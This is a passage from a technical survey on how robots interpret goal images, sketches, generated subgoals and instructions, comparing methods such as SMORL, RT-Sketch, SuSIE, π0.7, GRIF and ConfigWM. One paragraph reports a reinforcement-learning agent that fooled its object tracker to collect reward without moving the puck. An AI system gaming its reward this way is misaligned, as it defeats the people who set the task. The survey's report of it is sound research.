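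Suppose the cloth is in the wash and the robot can't bring it back. The robot can then ignore the cloth without choosing worse actions. This reduces the 32 possible choices of relevant features to 16, drawn from the fork, the plate, the lamp and the cup. More practice at the table won't reduce the number further, because the robot can change all four.

A second user with the same table and robot might want the cup at the far edge and not care about the fork. This user could provide the same photograph. The robot's recordings would also be the same, since they show how cups and forks move, not what either person wants. A method that uses only the recordings and the photograph must treat both users alike, so if it discards either object, it will be wrong for at least one of them.

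*CausalDreamer* (2026) divides its representation into four groups, according to whether the robot can control a feature and whether the feature helps to predict the reward. For the first user, the robot can control both the fork and the cup, but only the fork is relevant. A plate that only the guests may move would be uncontrollable but still relevant, because it determines where the fork goes. This is the right division, but to learn it the model needs training data with rewards for the task the user has in mind.

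What counts as controllable also depends on what the robot did in its recordings. If it never touched the cup, the cup would look like part of the background. Discarding the cup would suit the first user only as long as it was not in the way. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that removing information that seems irrelevant to the task could lead to unsafe decisions in unfamiliar situations. For example, a robot that has learned to ignore a full cup of tea may well hit it while reaching for the fork.

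## Goals described object by object

A robot's recordings at least show that the fork and the cup move separately. If the robot splits the goal image into objects, the problem becomes identifying which objects matter and which relations between them have to match the picture, rather than which pixels matter.

A photograph of a fork, a plate and a cup on a table leaves open which relations matter, but the possible goals are few enough to count if every relation that matters must match the photograph exactly. The table counts as a fourth item because "the plate is at the left end" is a relation between the plate and the table. If the fork must keep its place relative to the plate, and the plate relative to the table, then the fork must also keep its place relative to the table. Each goal therefore sorts the four items into groups. Items in the same group keep their arrangement from the photograph,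 and the groups can move independently.

There are 15 ways to sort the fork, plate, cup and table into groups. Copying the photograph literally puts all four in one group, while the user with the fork wants the fork and plate together and the table and cup each on their own. One photograph is consistent with all 15 groupings, and with ten objects plus the table there would be 678,570. But a person might plausibly want any of these goals, which is not true of the goals defined by most subsets of pixels.

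### Segmenting and matching

A system that works with objects has to do four things with a goal image:

1. **Segment.** Divide the goal image and the current image into objects. For each object, the result is a *mask* (the pixels it covers) or a *slot* (a short list of numbers that describes it).
2. **Match.** Pair the objects in the goal image with objects in the scene.
3. **Choose.** Keep only the pairs that matter to the task.
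4. **Compare.** Measure how far the chosen objects, or the relations between them, are from the goal.

The usual way to produce slots is to make them compete for parts of the image. Each patch is divided among the slots in shares that add up to one, so if one slot has 90% of a patch, the others split the remaining 10%. Each slot then updates its numbers, giving more weight to patches where its share is larger, and the process repeats. The model can learn to do this by reconstructing the image, without labels for the objects.

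*Slot-MPC* (Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2026) represents a scene as four slots of 128 numbers each. The slots come in no fixed order, so its planner, like the one in *Causal-JEPA* (2026), uses the Hungarian algorithm to pair them with the goal's slots so that the total distance is smallest. It then sums the squared differences over all pairs. A fork gets as many numbers as a tablecloth, which should remove the patch grid's bias towards large objects. When Spieler and colleagues compared masks instead of slots, the distance again favoured the background and large objects, and success at stacking fell from 42% to 30%.

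Slot-MPC was tested on four simulated tasks, with 50 trials of each. DINO-WM, which plans with image patches rather than slots, never succeeded. That comparison exaggerates the benefit of slots, because Slot-MPC starts each plan from a policy that imitates expert demonstrations. The other comparisons in the paper's results table are more informative.

| Version | Button (%) | Lever (%) | Stack (%) | Square (%) |
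|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Slot-MPC | 64 | 52 | 42 | 22 |
| Imitation policy alone | 64 | 52 | 36 | 18 |
| Without object slots | 62 | 48 | 20 | 4 |

Slots helped on the two harder tasks and made little difference on the others. The planner skips the third step and compares every slot with the goal image, so the comparison includes the cup as well as the fork.

It is less clear that slots make a planner robust to changes in appearance. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) compared a slot-based planner with DINO-WM and LeWM on Push-T. When they changed the look of individual objects, the slot planner held up best, DINO-WM's performance dropped moderately and LeWM's collapsed. They think the robustness comes mainly from the frozen pretrained features that the slot planner and DINO-WM both start from. A new background colour was difficult for all three.

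### Matching by appearance and scoring by position

An older approach uses different information for matching and for comparing. Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius (2020), in *Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations*, introduced a method called SMORL. Its vision model describes each object with two lists of numbers, $z^{\text{what}}$ for appearance and $z^{\text{where}}$ for position and size. For an object $g$ in the goal image, the robot finds the object $k$ in the scene that looks most like it, and its reward depends on where that object is:

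$$k = \arg\min_j \lVert z^{\text{what}}_j - z^{\text{what}}_g \rVert, \qquad r = -\lVert z^{\text{where}}_k - z^{\text{where}}_g \rVert.$$

If nothing in the scene looks similar enough, the robot gets a fixed penalty. A brighter lamp now causes problems only if it changes the fork's appearance enough to prevent a match or disturbs the estimate of the fork's position.

SMORL works on the objects in the goal image one at a time until all of them are in place. Zadaianchuk and colleagues tested it on a simulated arm that pushed pucks around a table and measured the pucks' average distance from their goals. With camera images and two pucks starting in random positions, SMORL did much better than two methods that use autoencoder distance. Given true coordinates instead of images, it could also rearrange three or four pucks, while a standard learner with the same coordinates failed.

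*Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels* (Haramati, Daniel and Tamar, 2024) keeps the same split between appearance and position, but its policy processes all the objects together. This matters when one object can get in another's way. In one task, two cubes had to enter a narrow corridor in the right order, and the new method did far better than SMORL even when SMORL was given the true positions.

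They also reimplemented SMORL and measured success rates, counting a trial as a success only if every cube reached its goal.

| Method | Source of the reward | Two cubes (%) | Three cubes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMORL | Images | 83.8 | 50.9 |
| Entity-centric | Images | 76.5 | 58.0 |
| Entity-centric | True positions | 96.8 | 91.9 |

The policies in all three rows act on camera images, so the last two rows show how much worse the method performs when the reward also comes from images. Haramati and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the object descriptions and to cubes hiding one another.

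An agent trained on three cubes, with rewards based on their true positions, put every cube in place in 72% of trials with four cubes, 57% with five and 40% with six. With six cubes, it still placed 83% of the individual cubes correctly.

Both methods score where each object is in the image, not where it is relative to another object. Suppose the plate is at 20 cm and the fork at 30 cm in the photograph, and the plate is now at 120 cm. Either method would push the plate back to 20. But once the robot has matched the objects, it can measure the relation with one subtraction:

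$$\big|(x_{\text{fork}} - x_{\text{plate}}) - (x^{g}_{\text{fork}} - x^{g}_{\text{plate}})\big|.$$

With the plate at 120, this is zero when the fork is at 130. It is the comparison the user wanted.

### Goal images that show different objects

A user might photograph a table at a friend's house and want the same arrangement at home, with different plates and forks. *Semantically Grounded Object Matching for Robust Robotic Scene Rearrangement* (Goodwin, Vaze and colleagues, 2021) uses laying a table as an example of this problem. Its method cuts each object out of the goal image and the image of the current scene, then scores it against a list of names using CLIP, a model that embeds pictures and text in the same space. Two objects match if their scores across the names are similar, so a green apple can match a red one because both score highly for "apple".

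The comparison of methods used photographs of household objects, with 2 to 10 objects in each scene. The table gives the percentage of objects matched correctly.

| Basis for matching | Same objects (%) | Different objects of the same kinds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 15.7 | 15.3 |
| Colour histogram | 69.6 | 13.7 |
| Features from an image classifier | 76.5 | 55.6 |
| CLIP with names | 70.1 | 74.2 |

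Matching objects by colour worked fairly well when the goal picture showed the same objects as the scene, but no better than guessing when it showed different ones. Using names instead, a real robot arm rearranged a highlighter, a stapler, some toy bricks and a citrus fruit to match a picture that contained none of those particular objects.

The user supplied the names given to CLIP, and in these tests they matched the objects present exactly. This in effect specified that an object's kind matters and its colour doesn't. That works for someone who wants any mug beside any plate, but it would not help someone who wants the blue mug on the left and the white one on the right, because both mugs would score highly for "mug".

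### Choosing the objects

Matching gives the robot a list of pairs that includes the cup, so something else must exclude the cup. Haramati and colleagues faced a small version of this problem because their images showed the robot's arm as well as the cubes, and the arm's position was irrelevant. They labelled the objects in 20 images by hand, which took five minutes, and trained a classifier to keep only the cubes when computing the reward. The same approach could exclude cups, but it would exclude them for every user.

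The framing of a photograph can also show which object the user means. In image-goal navigation, a robot must find the place where someone took a picture. Earlier versions used pictures taken at random locations, and many showed a bare wall or a hallway that could have been almost anywhere. *Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation* (Krantz, Lee and colleagues, 2022) replaced them with pictures of a particular object, such as one of several beds in a house.

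They generated candidate pictures from many angles around each object and kept those that showed more than 70% of its visible surface and in which the object filled enough of the frame. For an average chair, 17 of 178 candidates passed. They also redefined success as reaching the object from any side, so the camera's position no longer matters. *Instance-aware Exploration-Verification-Exploitation for Instance ImageGoal Navigation* (2024) describes the difference as recognising an object from a new viewpoint instead of maximising similarity to the goal image.

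This made the goal clearer, but the task was still hard. Krantz and colleagues trained a standard network on 3.5 billion steps of experience, and it found the right object in only about 5% of trials in unfamiliar houses. A later paper, *Navigating to Objects Specified by Images* (2023), uses a similar rule, requiring the robot to stop within a metre of the object.

Some objects also can't be identified without their surroundings. Krantz and colleagues give the example of a toilet, which looks much like any other. The tiles behind it are a nuisance feature, but they may be the only evidence of which bathroom the user means. A robot that keeps only the object from the goal image loses that evidence.

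A more direct method is to point at the objects. *MolmoB0T* (2026) trains robot policies entirely in simulation. To reduce the ambiguity of language, some of these policies accept points along with an instruction. The user supplies the first camera image of the attempt and the coordinates of one or more pixels on the intended objects. One policy takes two points for moving an object to a destination and one point for other tasks. Because the points are on an image of the current scene, the robot doesn't have to match the selected objects to a separate picture.

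A policy that used points and specialised in opening doors succeeded in 77.7% of simulated trials. The paper's best-known result, 79.2% success at moving objects on real tables, is not evidence for pointing because it came from a policy that did not use points.

In the fork example, the user could tap the fork and the plate. If this means that both objects matter and the cup doesn't, only two of the 15 goals remain. Either the fork and the plate must stay in the same arrangement relative to each other, or they must also stay in the same places on the table. A second photograph with the plate somewhere else would rule out the latter. The user could also name the objects in an instruction. In *SlotVLA* (2025), a robot told to put a bowl on a stove gave most weight to the slots for the gripper, the bowl and the stove.

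### Where objects are a poor description

Identical objects make matching ambiguous. If the goal image and the table each have four identical forks, this usually doesn't matter, because any pairing produces the same picture. It matters when the numbers differ. Haramati and colleagues gave their agent a goal image of three cubes in different colours and a table with twelve cubes, four of each colour. The agent gathered all four cubes of each colour around the place where the goal image showed one. This was impressive for an agent trained on three cubes, but the image would fit equally well if the user had wanted to move one cube of each colour and leave the other nine alone.

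Segmentation can also fail. When Haramati and colleagues replaced their vision model with one based on slots, the new model often put two cubes in the same slot, so the agent had only one location for both. The agent learned to push the cubes to the midpoint between their goals and almost never completed the task. Their usual model avoids this by using 24 small descriptions per image, each with only four numbers for appearance, so that one description can't easily represent two cubes.

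However, that model has trouble with objects unlike those in its training data. It represented long blocks as several cubes and mapped new colours to the nearest training colour, so two cubes of different colours could look the same. With blocks twice as long and twice as wide as the training cubes, success fell from 92% to 3%, partly because such blocks move differently when pushed.

Better segmentation seems to help. Nazirjonov and colleagues trained the same planner on slots of varying quality and found a correlation of 0.96 between its success on Push-T and a standard measure of how well the slots separated the objects. The gains levelled off once the slots were good, and did so early on a second task with small cubes. The researchers warn that segmentation measures are less informative when the objects that matter take up little of the scene.

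A robot can also exploit mistakes in segmentation. Zadaianchuk and colleagues first tried to identify objects by tracking them from frame to frame. The agent learned to hold its arm directly over a puck until the tracker confused the two, and then moved its arm to the goal and left the puck behind. So they switched to matching objects by appearance.

A list of objects and positions doesn't describe cloth or liquids very well. A folded napkin and a crumpled one can have the same centre, and tea has no fixed shape. *MolmoB0T* covers only rigid objects and objects with joints, such as doors and drawers, because deformable materials such as cloth are harder to simulate.

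Finally, the user may care about a property of an object instead of its position. Suppose the goal image shows a lit candle, and the candle on the table is in the right place but unlit. A method that matches objects by appearance and scores them by position could fail to recognise the unlit candle, or match the one in the image to a different candle that is already burning. Even if it matches the right candle, the robot gets the maximum reward without lighting it, because the candle is already in position.

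The object descriptions may still contain the necessary information. Haramati and colleagues trained an agent to turn two T-shaped blocks to a given orientation. Their vision model has no separate number for orientation, so the agent inferred it from the numbers for appearance. But the simulator provided the reward in that experiment, and the researchers had decided that orientation was what counted.

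## Sketches, borrowed photographs and generated goal images

A photograph shows everything in view, and the methods so far have to work out afterwards which parts matter. The user could give the robot a different picture, such as a drawing of only the plate and the fork.

### Drawing only what matters

Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *RT-Sketch*, trained a robot policy that takes a drawing as its goal. They wanted a goal that is as quick to give as an instruction but better at showing a layout. (One of their examples of an inconveniently long instruction asks for a fork 2 cm to the right of a plate.)

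Such a policy has to learn from recordings paired with drawings, and the team had about 80,000 recordings with no drawings. They produced the drawings and trained the policy in four steps:

1. They took the final frames of 500 recordings and traced them by hand, in black lines on white. The drawings show the tabletop, the drawers and the relevant objects, and leave out the robot's arm.
2. They took an existing network that turns photographs into line drawings and trained it further on the 500 pairs. Its original training data had five people's drawings of each image. Part of the loss counted only the closest of the five, so a drawing in any one valid style scored well.
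3. They ran the network on the final frame of every recording. This is hindsight relabelling with a sketch in place of the photograph.
4. They trained the policy to imitate the recorded actions, given the recent camera images and the goal. The training program picked the form of each goal at random: a line sketch, a sketch with blurred colour added, the output of an edge detector, or the original photograph.

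In the first step, the person tracing determines which features are relevant by choosing what to draw. The network then reproduces those choices across all the recordings.

Sundaresan and colleagues compared this policy with two others that learned from the same recordings, one with photographs as goals and one with written instructions. They had 62 people rate videos of the robots from 1 to 7 on whether the robot had done the task in the written description (semantic alignment) and whether the objects had ended up where the goal showed them (spatial alignment).

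The sketch policy did about as well as the others on five of six ordinary skills, such as moving one object near another or closing a drawer. The exception was standing a can upright, where the robot put the can in the right place and stopped without turning it the right way up.

The researchers then added five to nine irrelevant objects to each of 15 scenes. With these distractors, the sketch policy's ratings were 1.63 times the photograph policy's for spatial alignment and 1.5 times for semantic alignment. These ratios compare ratings, not success rates, but the sketch policy also did better on the other measurements. Its position error was 4.8 pixels, up from 3.5 on the same skill without distractors, while the photograph policy's error roughly doubled, from 3.9 to 8.0 pixels. The photograph policy disturbed the scene by retrying too often in 67% of trials, compared with 13% for the sketch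 policy.

The photograph policy may have failed because it was trained only on goals that matched the scene in nearly every detail, as goals from relabelled recordings do. The sketch policy had photographs as goals for only part of its training, so it may have depended less on such a close match. The absence of distractors from the sketch probably doesn't explain the difference. The experimenters reused goals from an existing catalogue and added the distractors to the scene afterwards, so the goal photographs probably didn't show them either.

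### What a sketch leaves undecided

In the fork example, the user would draw the edge of the table, the plate and the fork. Leaving out the cloth, the lamp and the cup reduces the 32 possible choices of relevant features to four, because the gap between fork and plate may or may not matter, and neither may the plate's place on the table. The user has to draw the plate somewhere, even if its position doesn't matter. RT-Sketch would presumably treat that position as part of the goal, since it was trained on sketches that show exactly where the objects ended up.

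Leaving something out of a sketch is also ambiguous. A missing cup could mean that the cup can be anywhere, or that the user wants it off the table. RT-Sketch tends to ignore objects that aren't in the sketch, so it would be a poor choice for someone who wants the table cleared. A plain line drawing of a lamp also doesn't show whether the lamp is on.

The sketches in the main tests were also unusually accurate, because the person drawing them traced a photograph of the finished arrangement. A user at home wouldn't have that photograph. When the same person drew free-hand with the photograph alongside, the error in moving one object near another rose from 3.5 to 7.2 pixels. Sundaresan and colleagues suggest drawing over the robot's current camera view. This would fix the perspective, but the user would still have to judge by eye where to draw an object in its new position. Someone who needs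 the fork at 10 cm rather than 9 cm may not be able to draw that precisely.

Tracings by six other people worked about as well as the original ones, so the policy hadn't just learned one person's style. But it sometimes moved the wrong object to the right place. The researchers suspect that the sketching network caused this, because it occasionally drew details that the real objects lacked. The policy could then have learned to accept a loose match between an object and its outline.

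### Photographs from somewhere else

Two years earlier, Cui and colleagues had tested whether a user could borrow a picture instead of making one. To ask for an open microwave, for example, the user would find two photographs on the internet, one of a closed microwave and one of an open one. Their method embeds both with a pretrained encoder $\psi$ and subtracts. It does the same with the robot's first and current camera images, and scores the current scene by how well the two changes agree:

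$$\cos\big(\psi(x_t) - \psi(x_0),\; \psi(g_f) - \psi(g_0)\big),$$

where $x_0$ and $x_t$ are the robot's images and $g_0$ and $g_f$ are the borrowed ones. The cosine is 1 when the two changes point in the same direction. Subtraction removes much of what the borrowed photographs have in common, such as the kitchen around the microwave, so the pair of pictures says more about the task than the second picture would alone. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues later trained embeddings specifically for this kind of before-and-after request, while Cui and colleagues used encoders as they came, with no robot training.

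The researchers tested the idea on recordings of a robot trying to turn knobs and open doors in a simulated kitchen, sometimes without success. The method scored and ranked every frame, and the researchers counted how many of the top 25 showed the task completed. The table gives the results for CLIP, which accepts both text and images.

| Form of the goal | Recordings of one task (%) | Recordings of all tasks (%) |
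|---|---|---|
| Images of the same kitchen | 90.8 | 77.3 |
| Internet images | 60.7 | 37.0 |
| Drawings | 41.9 | 16.7 |
| Text | 9.8 | 0.0 |

Picking frames at random from recordings of one task would have scored 11.4%, so text was no better than guessing. Internet images did much better, and in the harder setting they found correct frames about 14 times as often as random choice. A policy that used the scores from internet images as its reward reached 91% of an expert's performance, compared with 81% for one that only imitated the recordings.

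Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With drawings as goals and recordings of one task, CLIP scored 98% for one cabinet door and 0% for another. The best encoder also depended on the data. On real videos of people opening things, CLIP did far worse than two encoders trained on a smaller set of ordinary photographs. A user therefore couldn't easily tell in advance whether a borrowed picture would work.

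It almost certainly wouldn't for the fork. Cui and colleagues restrict the method to tasks with a clear visual change that doesn't depend on position. Internet photographs of laid tables would also usually show the fork on the left. Matching objects by name, as Goodwin and colleagues did, can transfer a layout from another scene, but comparing embeddings of whole images loses most of the layout.

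In the 2022 test, drawings worked much worse than images of the same scene, whereas RT-Sketch did better with sketches than with photographs when distractors were present. Sundaresan and colleagues attribute the difference to training, because their policy had learned from sketches and the 2022 encoders had not. Their sketches were also tracings of the robot's own workspace.

The conditions also differed. The 2022 test compared drawings with images that closely matched the scene, and RT-Sketch had no clear advantage over photographs either when there were no distractors. Together, the results suggest that sketches help a robot trained to interpret them, mainly when the available photograph no longer matches the room.

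### Generating the goal from the current view

An image generator can produce a goal image that matches the room by editing the robot's current camera image to show the result of an instruction. On the second evening, the camera image already shows a bare table, a dark lamp and a cup of tea in the middle. If the generator adds only the fork, nothing else differs between the goal image and the scene.

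The robot can copy such a picture exactly without doing harm, because the cup and the plate are already where the picture shows them. If somebody moves the plate, the next picture shows it in its new position. The robot still has no information that the cup is irrelevant, but it no longer needs that information for this task.

*Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models* (Black, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2023) introduced SuSIE, an early system of this kind. The researchers started with InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits photographs according to written instructions, and trained it further on about 45,000 robot recordings and 75,000 clips of people handling objects. Given one frame and the instruction, the model learned to produce a frame from a little later in the same recording. These pictures, called *subgoals*, show states on the way to the finished task.

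A separate goal-conditioned policy, trained with hindsight relabelling, carries out the movements without receiving the instruction. The editor produces a subgoal, the policy acts on it for a fixed number of steps, and the editor produces the next one from a new camera image.

Black and colleagues tested SuSIE on nine real tasks in three scenes. They compared it with RT-2-X, a much larger policy that follows instructions directly, and with a policy that received a real photograph of the finished task.

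| Scene | RT-2-X (%) | Real photograph of the result (%) | Generated subgoals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scene and objects | 43 | 83 | 87 |
| New background and distractors | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| New table surface, some new objects | 75 | 78 | 88 |

A generated image can be more useful than a real one. The real photograph showed the correct result but not how to hold a slippery plastic pepper, which was the main difficulty in the second scene. A generated subgoal image, set a few seconds ahead, shows the gripper around the pepper. The advantage therefore seems to come mostly from more precise guidance rather than from a better choice of relevant features.

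Subgoals can also help when something is hidden in the final picture, like the melon in the closed locker, as long as the instruction names the shelf.

### Subgoals in π0.7

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, use the same idea in a general-purpose robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. It is a vision-language-action model, a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, and can receive subgoal images alongside its written instructions. A second network with 14 billion parameters, built from an image-editing model trained on web data, generates these images. It takes the current views from up to three cameras and an instruction for the next step, such as "open the fridge door", and produces the same views as they should look when that step is done. The wrist camera's view is useful because it can show how to grip the handle, which the instruction doesn't mention.

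Three choices in the training matter for how the robot treats these pictures:

- Only a quarter of the training examples include subgoals. With a picture of the near future, predicting the robot's action becomes much easier, so the model might otherwise learn too little from the rest of its input.
- Among the real frames used as subgoals, a quarter come from the end of the current step and the others from up to four seconds ahead.
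- Many other subgoals are generated images, so the policy learns to work with the generator's imperfections.

The generator makes a new set of pictures whenever the instruction changes or four seconds have passed. Each set takes 1.25 seconds to make on four high-end processors, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime.

Ai and colleagues tested how well the model followed instructions with and without subgoals. It did well without them on simple requests, such as picking up a spoon. Subgoals improved its performance on less direct requests, such as picking up the object one would use to eat soup, or the fruit on the largest plate. The generator had learned from web images what such phrases refer to, so its picture showed the model which object was meant.

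The clearest result came from asking the robot to move food from a microwave to a fridge, a task the training data showed only in the opposite direction. Subgoals were critical to success. A policy trained on food going only into the microwave can easily fail to follow an instruction to take it out, but a picture of the food leaving the microwave is harder to confuse with the usual task. In a second reversal, with dishes going into the trash and trash into the dish bin, the model did much better than its predecessors even without subgoals.

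Subgoals also helped when a person talked the robot through long unfamiliar tasks, such as loading an air fryer, and when a robot had to fold laundry but only other robots had done so in the training data. They made little difference on short new tasks, such as spinning a desk fan or wiping a pair of headphones. They seem to help most when the policy would otherwise misinterpret the instruction or lack information about what the next movement should look like.

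These comparisons show that the generator often interpreted the instruction more accurately than the policy did. They don't test whether its pictures matched a particular person's wishes on details the instruction left out.

### Details the user did not mention

Someone who asks for a fork "beside the plate" hasn't said which side or how far away. A picture has to show the fork somewhere, so the generated image fixes both the side and the distance, and the robot then treats them as part of the user's request. Since people usually put forks on the left, a generator trained on web images may well draw it there. A more precise instruction would help only if the generator followed it accurately.

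Generators also get stated details wrong. *Incorporating Task Progress Knowledge for Subgoal Generation in Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes a system that produced a picture of a block moving right when the instruction was to push it left. It also produced pictures too blurry for the policy to identify the goal. The system makes a new picture if the robot hasn't reached the subgoal after a set time, which helps with an occasional blurry image. But that rule doesn't trigger a correction if the robot reaches the wrong subgoal by pushing the block right.

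Invented background items are less of a worry than a misplaced object. SuSIE's policy coped fairly well when the editor added items to the background, apparently because it attended mainly to the gripper and the object it had to move. An editor trained only on robot recordings added more such items, and success in the second scene fell from 50% to 30%, though that editor also got the task wrong more often.

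Errors can build up when each goal image is generated from the previous one instead of from the camera image. Chatterjee and colleagues tested this with simulated tasks of one to five steps. With goals from Gemini 3 Pro Image, a general-purpose image editor, one robot policy completed a single step 63.3% of the time and five steps in a row 4.4% of the time. If each step had succeeded independently at the single-step rate, the policy would have completed all five about 10% of the time, so the later images were probably worse than the first. SuSIE and π0.7 avoid some of these errors by starting from the camera image each time.

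Chatterjee and colleagues reduce unwanted changes by specifying where their generator may edit. Their method marks the region the object occupies now, predicts the region it should occupy afterwards, and then draws the result. During training, a penalty discourages changes outside the two regions. With these generated images, the same policy completed one step in 73.1% of trials, almost the same as with real goal images (73.6%), and five steps in 30.9%. Without the marked regions, five-step success was 1.1%. The method lost its advantage over Gemini on a second benchmark with more realistic scenes, where Gemini's goal images led to success in 12.5% of trials and the new method's in 10.4% at best.

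*Rethinking World-Action Model for Compositional and In-Context Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also treats subgoal generation as image editing. Its training gives extra weight to the area around the robot's gripper, where most changes caused by the robot occur. This is another choice about which features matter, since the training penalizes mistakes elsewhere in the image less.

Restricting the edit means assuming that anything the user didn't mention should stay as it is. This works for a request to move one fork, but much less well for "lay the table", because the user doesn't mention most of what should change.

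One advantage of generated goals over a learned distance or embedding is that a person can look at them. The user could see a fork on the wrong side of the plate and reject the picture before the robot moves. π0.7 produces new pictures every few seconds, too many for anyone to approve each one, but a user could approve a picture of the final arrangement. The user may still be unable to tell 9 cm from 10 cm in that picture. Chatterjee and colleagues' generator works in the flat image without estimating depth, and 10 cm covers fewer pixels at the far side of the table than at the near side.

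## Combining a goal image with an instruction

A user who gives the robot a photograph can add an instruction such as "Put the fork to the right of the plate, as in the picture." The instruction names the objects and the relation that matter, and the photograph shows how far apart the objects should be. In the success condition $\phi(s) = \phi(s_{\text{goal}})$, the instruction specifies the feature map $\phi$ and the photograph provides the value of $\phi(s_{\text{goal}})$. The photograph alone is consistent with all 32 choices of relevant features, while the instruction alone allows a fork 3 cm or 30 cm from the plate.

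To specify a single distance, the user could add "10 cm" to the instruction. A photograph is worthwhile when there are many such values, as in a full place setting with a folded napkin. *Bridging Language and Action* (2023), a survey of robots that follow instructions, describes a similar way of dividing information between image and instruction, and concludes that policies that take both as input are often the most robust.

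### Matching a sentence to a change

Myers, He and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Representations for Instruction Following*, introduced an early method, GRIF, that connects sentences to pairs of images. They wanted a robot that follows instructions, but only 7,000 of their 54,000 recordings came with one. Hindsight relabelling could still turn the other 47,000 into training data for goal images. So they built two encoders that produce the same kind of task embedding, $f(\ell)$ from an instruction $\ell$ and $h(s_0, g)$ from a start image $s_0$ and a goal image $g$. Training has three steps:

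1. On the labelled recordings, train the encoders to give similar embeddings to an instruction and an image pair from the same recording, and different embeddings to mismatched ones.
2. Freeze both encoders.
3. Train a policy to imitate the recorded actions, using instruction embeddings for the labelled recordings and image-pair embeddings for all of them.

The first step uses a contrastive loss. Let $C(s_0, g, \ell)$ be the cosine similarity between $h(s_0, g)$ and $f(\ell)$. For an instruction, its own image pair and $k$ image pairs from other recordings, the loss is

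$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(C(s_0, g, \ell)/\tau\big)}{\exp\big(C(s_0, g, \ell)/\tau\big) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \exp\big(C(s_0^i, g^i, \ell)/\tau\big)}.$$

The fraction is the probability of picking the right pair out of $k+1$, and $\tau$ controls how strongly it responds to differences in similarity. A second term covers the reverse task, picking the right instruction for a pair. Half of each training batch consists of recordings taken in the dataset's stored order, so many share a scene. Without these shared scenes, the encoders could match "put the mushroom in the metal pot" to its images just by detecting a mushroom.

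Myers and colleagues tested GRIF on 15 new instructions in three toy-kitchen scenes, and it succeeded in at least 60% of trials for each instruction. A policy trained only on the labelled recordings and their instructions never succeeded. For "put the knife on the purple cloth", GRIF succeeded in seven of ten trials and the best alternative method in two.

They also tested a version without the start image, so the encoder had to match each instruction to the goal image alone. They write that this version failed almost completely, but their results table lists its average success rate on eight tasks as 41%, compared with 74% for GRIF. The column showing near-total failure, with an average of 8%, is labeled as a different version, one without CLIP's pretrained weights. The table's headings or the text may be wrong, but removing the start image lowered the success rate whichever is correct.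 In a separate test, GRIF had to find the image pair for an instruction among 256 candidates, and the right pair was in its top five 86% of the time. Every reduced version, including the one without the start image, scored below 73%.

### What a change reveals and hides

Comparing two images helps because instructions mostly describe what should change. "Move the pan to the front" is a good description of how a photograph of a pan, a knife and a towel differs from an earlier one, but a poor caption for that photograph alone. An instruction that mentions the plate can also settle whether the fork's position depends on the plate or on the table, which a before-and-after pair of photographs leaves open.

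Some changes between the two images are incidental, such as when the user nudges the cup while laying the fork, or the light changes. GRIF's training partly discourages encoding these changes. If no instruction mentions the nudge, encoding it only makes the image pair less similar to its instruction. But a side effect that regularly accompanies the task can stay in the embedding. For example, a robot's arm usually finishes beside the object it has just moved, so the arm's position helps to identify the instruction.

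A feature that should stay as it is poses a different problem. Suppose the user wants the fork laid and the candle left burning. The candle burns in both photographs, so comparing them doesn't show whether the user wants it left burning or doesn't care about it. The instruction probably won't mention the candle either, since people rarely list everything a robot should leave alone.

Matching images to sentences may also reduce precision. "Place the knife in front of the microwave" gives no distance, so distinguishing 9 cm from 10 cm does not improve the match. The encoder may therefore discard the difference, even though the photograph was taken to capture such detail. GRIF's tests could not have revealed this loss, because they counted a placement as successful if the knife was in the correct quarter of the scene and lined up with the microwave.

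### Letting the sentence shape the distance

GRIF's policy receives either an instruction or an image pair, but not both. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use text and images together in *World Models with Configurable Perception*. Their system, ConfigWM, plans much as DINO-WM does, but its encoder takes a short text query, such as "red T block", along with each image. The same query shapes the embeddings of the current and goal images before the planner compares them. If the query removes the cup from both embeddings, the cup's position can't affect the distance between them.

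The tests used three simulated tasks: steering a ball between two rooms, pushing a T-shaped block, and moving a cube with a robot arm. Shen and colleagues added up to eight moving distractors that looked like the target but had other colours. For the cube task, they tiled whole scenes with differently coloured arms into one image. The table compares ConfigWM with the same planner using ordinary DINOv2 features and no query. They trained each model with the same number of distractors it faced in the test.

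| Task | Random actions (%) | DINOv2, no distractors (%) | DINOv2, eight (%) | ConfigWM, no distractors (%) | ConfigWM, eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 30 | 98.0 | 52.7 | 97.3 | 94.0 |
| T block | 4 | 58.7 | 4.0 | 49.3 | 36.0 |
| Cube | 53 | 81.3 | 53.3 | 83.3 | 68.0 |

On average, ConfigWM kept 83.8% of its distractor-free success with eight distractors, while the methods without a query kept 42.0%. The cube results inflate both figures, because random actions succeed about half the time on that task. ConfigWM lost half its advantage over random actions there, and the DINOv2 planner lost all of its advantage. ConfigWM's success on the T block was also modest even without distractors. LeWM, which trains its own encoder, reached 81.3% there without distractors but fell to 6.0% with eight.

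The encoder learned what to ignore from pairs of cluttered and clean images. Each pair comes with a query, and the clean image shows only what the query calls for. For "red T block", it keeps the red block, the pusher and the target marker. The encoder learns to predict the DINOv2 features of the clean image from the cluttered image and the query, so the clean images already specify which features matter. Shen and colleagues could produce 57 million such pairs because they had added the distractors themselves.

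For the dining table, someone would have to supply clean images that show only the fork and the plate. The embedding would still include the plate's position on the table, because the clean image shows it. ConfigWM's queries in these tests name a coloured object, not a relation. A query that named the fork and the plate would give the same information as tapping them on a screen, and would leave two of the 15 possible goals.

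Shen and colleagues also trained the encoder on real videos. A vision-language model proposed irrelevant objects, an image editor inserted them, and the untouched frame served as the clean image. The resulting features contained much less information about the inserted objects and almost as much about the relevant ones. However, the untouched frame still shows everything that was originally in the room, so the encoder learns to remove the inserted objects but isn't trained to remove a cup that was already there. The researchers haven't yet used these encoders for planning.

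### Giving a policy both

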